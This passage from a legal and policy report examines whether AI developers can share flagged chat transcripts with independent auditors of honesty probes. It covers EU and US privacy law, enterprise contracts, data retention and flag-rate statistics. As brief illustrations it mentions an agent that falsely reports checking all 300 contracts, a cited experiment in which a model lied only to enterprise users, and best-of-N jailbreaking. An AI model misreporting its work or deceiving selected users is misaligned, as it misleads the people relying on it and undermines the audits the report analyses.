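A processor handles personal data on a controller's behalf and follows its instructions. If the auditor were the developer's processor, the developer could rely on its own legal basis, and the two would sign a contract setting out what the auditor may do with the data. However, the auditor would have little independence, because it would have to follow the developer's instructions.

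An auditor that chooses its own sample, decides what counts as deception and publishes without approval is more likely to be a controller. If it is one, it needs its own legal basis and, for health data, its own exemption.

The distinction also affects whether redaction can take a transcript outside the GDPR. Under the EDPB's draft, a processor has to judge whether data is personal from the controller's perspective. The developer can identify the woman, so the redacted transcript would be personal data for an auditor working as its processor, even if the auditor had no idea who she was. An independent auditor can judge this from its own perspective, so redaction is more likely to work for that auditor.

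The EDPB points out that the CJEU has held that someone who helps decide the purposes and means of processing can be a joint controller without access to the data. An auditor who writes the test for an enclave could therefore share responsibility for the processing inside it, even without seeing any conversations. If the auditor also hides the grading instructions from the developer, the developer may find it hard to show that the processing is lawful.

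### What users must know

The SRB ruling is clearest on notice. When a controller collects personal data, it has to tell people who may receive it, or at least which categories of recipient. The CJEU held that this duty depends on whether the data is personal for the controller when it collects it, so it doesn't matter whether the comments were anonymous for Deloitte. One aim of the duty is to let people decide whether to hand over their data.

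A developer that plans to show transcripts to auditors should therefore mention the auditors in its privacy notice before it collects the conversations. If it added "independent safety auditors" to the notice in June, the woman's conversation from May would still be a problem. The GDPR allows a company to tell people about a new purpose before it starts using their data for that purpose, but it is unclear whether doing so would make up for leaving a recipient out of the original notice.

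The auditor may have its own duty to inform users. A controller that gets personal data from someone else normally has to inform the people concerned within a month, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. That exception should cover an auditor who can't identify the users.

A user can also ask the developer afterwards who received her data. In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the CJEU held that a company must generally name the actual recipients, so a category such as "auditors" would not be enough.

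The Council wants to relax some information duties in low-risk situations, but a developer would struggle to argue that showing an outside auditor a conversation about multiple sclerosis is low-risk.

### Sending the transcript abroad

The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside the European Economic Area. A transfer to the United Kingdom is fairly simple because the European Commission has decided that British law protects personal data adequately. A similar decision for the United States covers only organisations that have joined the EU–US Data Privacy Framework. To join, an organisation must be under the authority of the Federal Trade Commission or the Department of Transportation, which rules out most nonprofits.

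The developer and its nonprofit auditor would probably have to sign standard contractual clauses, which are contract terms approved by the European Commission. They would also have to assess whether American law could undermine the protections in those clauses. This would still be true if the transcript stayed on a server in Ireland and the auditor read it from the United States, because regulators treat remote access by another organisation as a transfer.

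No court or regulator has decided whether the transfer rules apply when the transcript is personal data for the developer but anonymous for the auditor. The EDPB says the controller must still comply with all its GDPR obligations for such data. A developer could argue that no personal data has reached the auditor. Until the question is decided, signing the clauses is the safer choice.

### The Stored Communications Act

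For a user in Ohio, the main federal law would be the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It bars companies that offer electronic communication or remote computing services to the public from knowingly disclosing the contents of users' communications. Congress wrote it with email and rented computers in mind, and it is unclear whether it covers chatbots.

A developer could argue that the user is writing to the company itself, not using it to reach another person. The Act allows the intended recipient of a message to consent to its disclosure, so the developer could give that consent itself. A user could reply that a chatbot is a remote computing service, which the Act defines as computer storage or processing offered to the public. On this view, she sent the leaflets for processing, as she might upload a spreadsheet to an online accounting service.

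The Stored Communications Act protects content on remote computing services only if the provider may access it solely for storage and processing. A developer that trains its models on users' chats could fall outside this part of the Act, while one that promises never to look at them would be covered. In *Snap v. Superior Court* (2024), a California appeals court accepted a similar argument about Snap and Meta, which use their customers' content for their own business. California's Supreme Court then agreed to review the ruling.

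If the Act does apply, two exceptions could allow the disclosure. One is the user's consent, which courts sometimes find in a company's terms of service. Terms that mention staff review to improve the model may not cover an outside audit. The other exception covers disclosure that is "necessarily incident" to providing the service or protecting the provider's rights or property. A developer could argue that keeping the service safe requires checking it, but a court might doubt that an audit was necessary if the chatbot had worked without one for years.

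Companies can give non-content records to anyone except a government body. A nonprofit could therefore receive the number of flags, while a government institute might need consent or legal process. Content includes any information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a message, so a cluster summary might well count as content. The law lists no exception for safety audits.

### California and other states

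California's Consumer Privacy Act is more permissive, allowing a business to share personal information with a service provider for listed purposes, including verifying the quality or safety of its own service. The sharing must be reasonably necessary and proportionate, and consistent with what the consumer would expect or with another compatible purpose the business has disclosed. The contract must also prohibit the service provider from using the data for its own purposes, so an auditor who wanted to reuse transcripts in its own research might not qualify as a service provider.

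The California law also gives contracts more weight than the EDPB does. Information counts as deidentified if nobody can reasonably link it to a particular consumer, the business publicly commits not to re-identify it, and the business binds recipients to the same rules by contract. A transcript that the auditor could trace to a consumer with a web search would still fail the first condition.

California's wiretapping law, which generally requires consent from everyone in a conversation, could also apply if an auditor's test read messages in transit. Testing stored conversations would carry less risk.

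Washington State's My Health My Data Act is stricter about health details such as the multiple sclerosis. Under the Act, a company generally needs separate consent to share health data with a third party, unless sharing it is necessary for something the consumer requested. In any state, the FTC can act against a company that breaks its own privacy promises. A developer that has told users no outsider will read their chats would therefore have to change that promise before collecting the conversations it plans to show auditors.

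### Audit laws and access to conversations

Several American states have turned to audits and other outside checks on AI companies. California's SB 813 concerns private organisations that verify AI models, and its AB 1405 concerns the registration of AI auditors. Illinois SB 315 concerns outside audits of frontier developers. New York's RAISE Act focuses on published safety frameworks and incident reports.

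None of these measures can create a legal obligation under the GDPR, because they are not EU or member-state law. A state also can't add an exception to the federal Stored Communications Act. A general duty to give auditors the records they need would not settle whether developers must share American users' flagged conversations. An auditor could argue that these conversations are records of how the monitor performed, while a developer could argue that legislators meant only test results and internal policies. To settle this, a law would have to mention users' conversations explicitly and set rules for how auditors must protect them.

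The EU's AI Act could create a qualifying legal obligation. Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models and to appoint independent experts to do so. The article mentions access to the model through programming interfaces and other technical means, including source code, but not access to users' conversations. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand any additional information it needs to assess whether a developer complies with the Act.

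If the Commission used Article 91 of the AI Act to demand flagged conversations, the developer would have a much stronger legal basis for sharing them than in a voluntary audit. However, the Act leaves the GDPR in force, so the developer would still need an exemption to share information about the woman's illness. The exemption for substantial public interest requires a law with specific safeguards for the people concerned, and a general power to request information probably doesn't contain enough of them.

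### The four methods under these rules

Unredacted transcripts are clearly personal data for the auditor. Redacted transcripts are most likely to count as anonymous if an independent auditor reads them on the developer's premises, without web search or a way to make copies. Redacted copies sent to the auditor would be much less likely to count as anonymous.

Cluster summaries contain no individual records, but they can still reveal something about one person. In an EDPB example, every member of a team gives a low score in a staff survey, so a manager who sees only the totals still learns what each person thinks. Similarly, if a cluster described patients of one small clinic who all had the same disease, anyone who knew that a particular patient was in the cluster would learn the diagnosis.

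Anthropic's threat model relies partly on attacks costing more than they are worth. The EDPB lets a company weigh the value of the data against the cost of getting it, but warns against assuming that nobody has a motive.

Noisy statistics fit the EDPB's approach best. To test whether an inference depends on someone's data, the EDPB suggests comparing results produced with and without that person's records, and differential privacy limits the difference between them. But the test in the EDPB's draft is whether what a reader believes would be "significantly different", which doesn't translate directly into a value of epsilon. A regulator might accept an epsilon of 1, but an epsilon of 5 would be hard to defend because it can turn a slight suspicion into near certainty.

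An enclave can limit what the auditor sees to noisy totals. But the grading model inside still processes information about the woman's illness, so the developer needs a legal basis and an exemption. The EDPB also distinguishes encryption from anonymisation, because someone with the key can decrypt the data.

| Method | Personal data for the auditor? | Main question still open | What could settle it |
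|---|---|---|---|
| Redacted transcripts | Probably, unless the auditor is independent and has few ways to identify anyone | Whether free text can be anonymous for one reader | The final EDPB guidelines, or a court ruling that applies SRB to chat transcripts |
| Cluster summaries | Probably not, if clusters are large and varied | How far a developer must guard against planted conversations | The final EDPB guidelines |
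| Noisy statistics | Very unlikely at a small epsilon | Which epsilon is small enough | Guidance from the EDPB or a national regulator |
| Enclave | Very unlikely if only noisy totals leave it | Whether the auditor is a joint controller, and which exemption covers health data | A CJEU ruling, or an EU law on AI audits |

For American users, the largest open question is whether the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, which an appeals court ruling would answer. In Europe, a developer can get advice from its regulator without waiting for a lawsuit. The GDPR requires it to assess the risks before starting a project that could seriously affect people's privacy, and to consult the regulator if high risks remain. The regulator then has up to eight weeks to give written advice, or fourteen in complex cases. Ireland's regulator could also ask the European Data Protection Board for an opinion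 that would guide regulators across the EU, as it did in 2024 on personal data in AI models.

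## What enterprise contracts and customer-held data put out of reach

A developer's contract with a business customer may forbid showing a conversation to an auditor even where the law would allow it. Banks, law firms and hospitals send language models other people's confidential information, and many of them buy the service on the promise that no outsider will read it.

### Other people's secrets

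Suppose a law firm is advising a company on a secret takeover. It asks an agent to check 300 of the target's contracts for clauses that a change of owner would trigger. The agent opens only 40 but reports that it checked all 300, and the developer's honesty probe flags the conversation. If an auditor read it, the firm would break its promise of confidentiality to its client and might weaken the client's right to keep its lawyers' advice out of court. The auditor would also know about the takeover before investors did.

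Removing names helps less here than with a consumer's chat, because the deal itself is confidential. Redacting the contract text would protect more, but if the agent had misstated what a clause meant, redaction would also remove the evidence of that error.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* summarises what more than 100 business customers told the company. When they add a supplier that stores sensitive data, they have to notify their own customers, rewrite contracts, and satisfy internal rules on storage and audits. Many also work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. They accepted that a human reviewer can confirm real misuse and clear false alarms, but they wanted their own staff to review the flags.

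According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026), eight members of a group of bank security chiefs spent months with Anthropic setting out who should hold the data and the encryption keys, what automated systems could see, and when a human could look.

The same customers have reason to want an audit, since the agent in the example misled the law firm. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, argues in Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026) that customers of any large cloud provider should think about independent assurance, because they need ways to test whether the provider's controls work. But a customer who wants that assurance might still refuse to let an auditor read its files.

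### What the usual terms permit

A developer normally handles a business customer's data as a processor, on the customer's instructions. Anthropic's *API and data retention* confirms this for customers who use Claude through Anthropic's own API. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed version of Claude, the cloud provider is the processor, so an auditor would also need that provider's cooperation. According to its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, OpenAI also signs data processing agreements with businesses and offers healthcare customers the additional contract that US health-privacy law requires.

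The GDPR requires a processor's contract to include a right of audit, but the right belongs to the customer, who can use it in person or appoint someone. An auditor chosen by the developer gets nothing from it. The other usual terms don't help much either:

| Usual term | What it allows | Does it allow disclosure to an auditor the developer chose? |
|---|---|---|
| Processing on instructions | Uses the customer has asked for | Only if the customer instructs it |
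| Confidentiality | Sharing with staff and advisers who need the information to carry out the contract | Doubtful |
| Limits on subprocessors | Using other companies to help deliver the service, with the customer's authorisation | Doubtful, because a subprocessor also works on the customer's instructions |
| Exception for abuse monitoring | Review of flagged content by the developer's own staff | No, unless the contract mentions outsiders |
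| Zero data retention | Processing without storing prompts or responses | There is usually nothing left to disclose |

A developer's lawyer could argue that the auditor is an adviser and that checking a safety monitor is part of providing the service. This argument is weakest for independent auditors, whose findings are the most valuable, because they may publish findings the developer dislikes, whereas an adviser works for the developer.

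Anthropic's rules for its own reviewers show how narrow the monitoring exception can be. Eligible customers can get a log of each time an Anthropic employee views their API data. As of June 2026, Anthropic's *Access Transparency* listed only two permitted reasons for a view: a safety or usage-policy investigation, and an incident affecting the customer. Anthropic calls the list closed and promises to update the page if it adds a reason. Auditing a probe's accuracy fits neither reason, so Anthropic would have to add a third to the page, where customers could see it.

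The log doesn't record automated processing, so a customer with an empty log knows that no Anthropic employee has viewed its content, but not how often a classifier has scored it.

### From zero retention to thirty days and back

Until June 2026, eligible business customers could use Anthropic's models under zero data retention. In April, the company had completed an internal report on how changing its retention policies could improve its safeguards. From 9 June, it required all prompts and responses for its new Mythos and Fable models to be kept for 30 days, on every platform that offered them.

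Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company stores conversations with these models because some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one works. A system that checks each request and then deletes it can't detect the pattern. Anthropic promised that nobody at the company could read the stored conversations by default, that only a small group of approved reviewers could open flagged ones, and that a tamper-proof log would record each access.

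Metz reported for Bloomberg in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic had acknowledged that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule, and that this could hurt its business if competitors did not follow.

OpenAI did not follow Anthropic in requiring data logs, and on 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the two approaches. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that automated systems look for patterns across related interactions while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure. OpenAI is also developing a version that stores the content on its own machines, encrypted with keys only the customer holds. OpenAI staff see the category and severity of an alert, but not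 the conversation.

Anthropic announced enterprise frontier safeguards on 1 September, twelve weeks after its retention rule took effect, and gave eligible customers zero retention on two Fable models until the new system was ready. A public beta opened on 23 November. It works roughly as follows:

1. The customer provides storage in its own cloud account, and controls the encryption keys and access rules.
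2. Encrypted records of its traffic go into that storage for 30 days. They can include prompts, responses and the model's reasoning, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026).
3. Anthropic's software, run by the cloud service, scans the records periodically. Metz describes these as "occasional 15-minute scans".
4. If the software finds a possible problem, it creates a Safety Case. This contains details such as the category of harm, the status of the case and the IDs of the flagged transcripts, as Abdullahi explains in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, but no prompts or responses.
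5. The customer and Anthropic both get an alert. The customer's security team reviews the transcripts and reports back to Anthropic, which can't open them.

On Bedrock and the Google-managed service, the cloud provider operates the safeguards and all the data stays in its environment, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026).

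OpenAI is also testing private inference with a few customers. Metz reports that the method would hide prompts and responses from OpenAI even while the model processes them.

### What survives when a probe fires

A probe reads activations while the model is computing them, so it doesn't need stored text. Both companies run automated safety checks on zero-retention traffic, which they describe mainly as a defence against misuse. Their published terms mention neither activation probes nor checks for deception. The closest match is that both new systems aim to detect agents that go beyond what their users intended. An honesty probe could therefore run under any of these arrangements, except perhaps private inference, but the terms don't show that one does.

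The arrangements differ more in what they leave behind for an auditor:

| Arrangement | Where the text is afterwards | What the developer keeps after a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 30-day retention | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | The conversation, if Anthropic holds the data |
| Anthropic, older zero retention | Nowhere, unless the customer keeps its own copy | Possibly the conversation, for up to two years |
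| Anthropic, enterprise frontier safeguards | In the customer's storage, encrypted | An alert and monitoring metadata |
| OpenAI, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | On the customer's infrastructure | The alert's category and severity |
| OpenAI, private inference | Hidden from OpenAI | Not yet public |

Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for up to two years even under a zero-retention contract. This exception might not cover the conversations an audit needs, because it applies to content flagged by Anthropic's "trust and safety systems", and a customer could object that it agreed to this to address its own misconduct, not the model's. The exception also doesn't by itself allow Anthropic to show the conversations it keeps to an outside auditor.

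It is unclear how this exception applies to the new safeguards. Anthropic lists it under a heading that covers every arrangement, but according to Help Net Security, the company says that neither it nor its cloud partners keep copies once the data reaches the customer's storage. A customer would want this settled in its contract.

Exame notes that the customer's own staff can't directly read the encrypted records, which are in a protected format. To review a flagged transcript, the law firm would probably have to match the transcript's ID to a log kept by the firm's own software. Without such a log, the firm would know only that something had gone wrong in a conversation with a certain ID.

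Without the text of a conversation, nobody can rerun a probe on it. A developer that trained a better honesty probe in December couldn't use it on November's zero-retention traffic, because recomputing the activations requires the conversation. Logging mistakes would also be permanent. When an internal setting at Anthropic switched off both blocking and the recording of flags for contractors' chats, the flags could be recovered only from the raw transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

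Private inference would be the hardest case. If it ran the model in an enclave, the probe could run there too and release only a score or a count. OpenAI would have to build the probe in from the start, since it couldn't add one from outside.

### Half the traffic out of sight

Suppose contracts put half of a developer's traffic beyond the auditor's reach, and the probe flags 0.1% of the other half. The flag rate for all traffic is

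overall rate = (1 − e) × f + e × x

where e is the excluded share, f the flag rate in the traffic the auditor can examine, and x the unknown flag rate in the excluded traffic. If the probe flagged none of the excluded conversations, the overall rate would be 0.05%. If it flagged all of them, the rate would be just over 50%. With 10 million conversations, the auditor would know about 5,000 flags, and the number it didn't know about could be anything from zero to 5 million.

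No probe in use would flag everything, so an auditor could narrow the range by making assumptions. If the flag rate in business traffic were between a tenth and ten times the visible rate, the overall rate would be between 0.055% and 0.55%. But the auditor would have little basis for that assumption. Businesses probably give models more long tasks, which would raise the rate because an agent can falsely report them as finished, and ask for less fiction, which would lower it because fiction often sets off false alarms.

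The developer could close the gap by counting flags without keeping any text. If the probe flagged 10,000 of the 5 million excluded conversations, the total would be 15,000 in 10 million, or 0.15%. The developer could also report the rates for business customers and consumers separately. If the business rate were twice the consumer rate, the auditor could ask why.

A count of flags doesn't show how many were correct. If 8% of the 5,000 visible flags were correct, that would be 400 real cases. Anywhere from none to all of the 10,000 flags without text could also be correct, so the precision for all traffic could be between 2.7% and 69%. A count could also hide a serious problem. In the experiment by Hollinsworth and colleagues, the model lied only to users marked as enterprise customers. If a deployed model did this in 40 conversations, the count would rise from 10,000 to 10,040, which would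 be easy to miss.

The excluded share, e, matters a great deal because it equals the width of the range. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* cites CNBC's report that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, but revenue is a poor guide to the number of conversations. Many business conversations also aren't under zero retention. Anthropic's older zero-retention arrangement, for example, leaves out the ordinary chat interface of its Team and Enterprise plans. The developer would still have the text of those chats, and only the contract would stop an auditor from reading them. An auditor should therefore ask separately for the share of traffic with no stored text and the share with stored text that the contract protects.

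### Counting without the text

Counts would be the easiest evidence for customers to accept, because they contain nothing a customer wrote. They could still embarrass a customer if a reader could tell which company they came from, so the developer should publish totals across many customers. To protect each customer with differential privacy, it could count at most 100 flags from any one of them and add random noise to the total. At an epsilon of 1, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 141, or 1.4% of a total of 10,000 flags. However, the cap would undercount flags from the largest customers.

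The auditor would also need a way to check the count. The developer could enter each conversation and its score in a hash tree, then delete the text. Anthropic's zero-retention terms already let the company keep hashes briefly for some technical features, but an audit would need the hashes for months, so the terms would have to change.

Customer-held data has an advantage over consumer chats because the developer can't rewrite or delete a log that the law firm keeps itself. With the firm's permission, an auditor could check conversations from that log against the tree and find any missing or altered entries. A second record of this kind exposed the gaps in OpenAI's Hugging Face transcripts.

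### Asking customers for more

A developer could write an audit clause into new contracts, but existing contracts would stay as they are until renewal. A customer also can't always agree on behalf of the people whose secrets it holds, so a law firm, for example, would still have to ask its client.

Anthropic's retreat over the 30-day rule suggests that customers would resist a contract clause giving auditors access to their conversations. Anthropic had made retention a condition of using its best models, but large customers got it to offer an alternative within three months. They objected mainly to Anthropic storing the data and to its staff reviewing it, and found automated monitoring acceptable if it met their regulators' standards. They would therefore be more likely to accept a clause that let an auditor's software check the conversations than one that let people read them.

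A developer could also ask the customer for consent each time the probe flags a conversation. OpenAI's system already allows customers to share content when they appeal a decision or help investigate abuse, and a developer could add an option to share it with an auditor. The conversations customers agreed to share might not be typical, because a customer might hide a case that embarrassed it in front of its own clients, or share only the cases it was angry about. If customers shared 20% of flagged conversations and 8% of those flags were right, the precision for all flagged conversations could be anywhere from 1.6% to 81.6%.

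The customer could instead send a verdict. Its staff already review flagged transcripts under Anthropic's new safeguards and report back, so the auditor could give them a definition of deception and ask for "yes", "no" or "cannot tell". The law firm's lawyers would be better than an outsider at judging whether an agent had misread a contract. At a precision of 8%, they would read 12 or 13 flagged conversations for every real case, which would take about two hours at ten minutes each. Some customers would review carelessly, which the auditor could measure by adding invented transcripts with known answers.

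The auditor could run its tests in the customer's cloud, where Anthropic's software already scans the encrypted records. A grading model could read each flagged conversation there and release only its answer. If 100 customers each added differentially private noise to their own total, at an epsilon of 1 per conversation, the noise in the combined total would have a standard deviation of only about 14. Anthropic would no longer own the machine, so it would lose its most obvious opportunity to tamper with an enclave. But the cloud provider might not be neutral either, since Amazon sells Claude through Bedrock.

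Rerunning the probe would be harder than grading the text because it requires the model's weights, which a developer won't copy into every customer's account. The auditor could rerun it only where the model already runs, such as in Amazon's own environment for Bedrock. Anthropic also promises to use the stored data only for automated safety monitoring, so customers would have to agree that this includes an audit of the monitor.

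### How to find out what customers accept

The public evidence so far comes from the companies' own announcements. Anthropic's post on its safeguards quotes many satisfied customers, but Help Net Security points out that the roughly 100 companies behind the design were a self-selected group of large buyers.

Data on which settings customers choose would be more informative. In Anthropic's system, customers choose separately whether to store the data themselves, hold the keys, and switch off human review by Anthropic. The share who leave human review on would show how many tolerate an outsider reading flagged conversations, at least when the outsider works for Anthropic. OpenAI could likewise publish how often customers share content after an alert.

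A developer could also test the proposals by offering 400 customers one of four clauses at random when their contracts renew: counts only, verdicts from the customer's own staff, an auditor's test in the customer's cloud, or redacted transcripts for the auditor. With 100 customers in each group, it could measure an acceptance rate of 60% to within about ten percentage points. The developer should report the results by industry and by share of traffic, because if 60 customers accepted a clause but the other 40 sent 80% of the group's traffic, the clause would cover only a fifth of that traffic.
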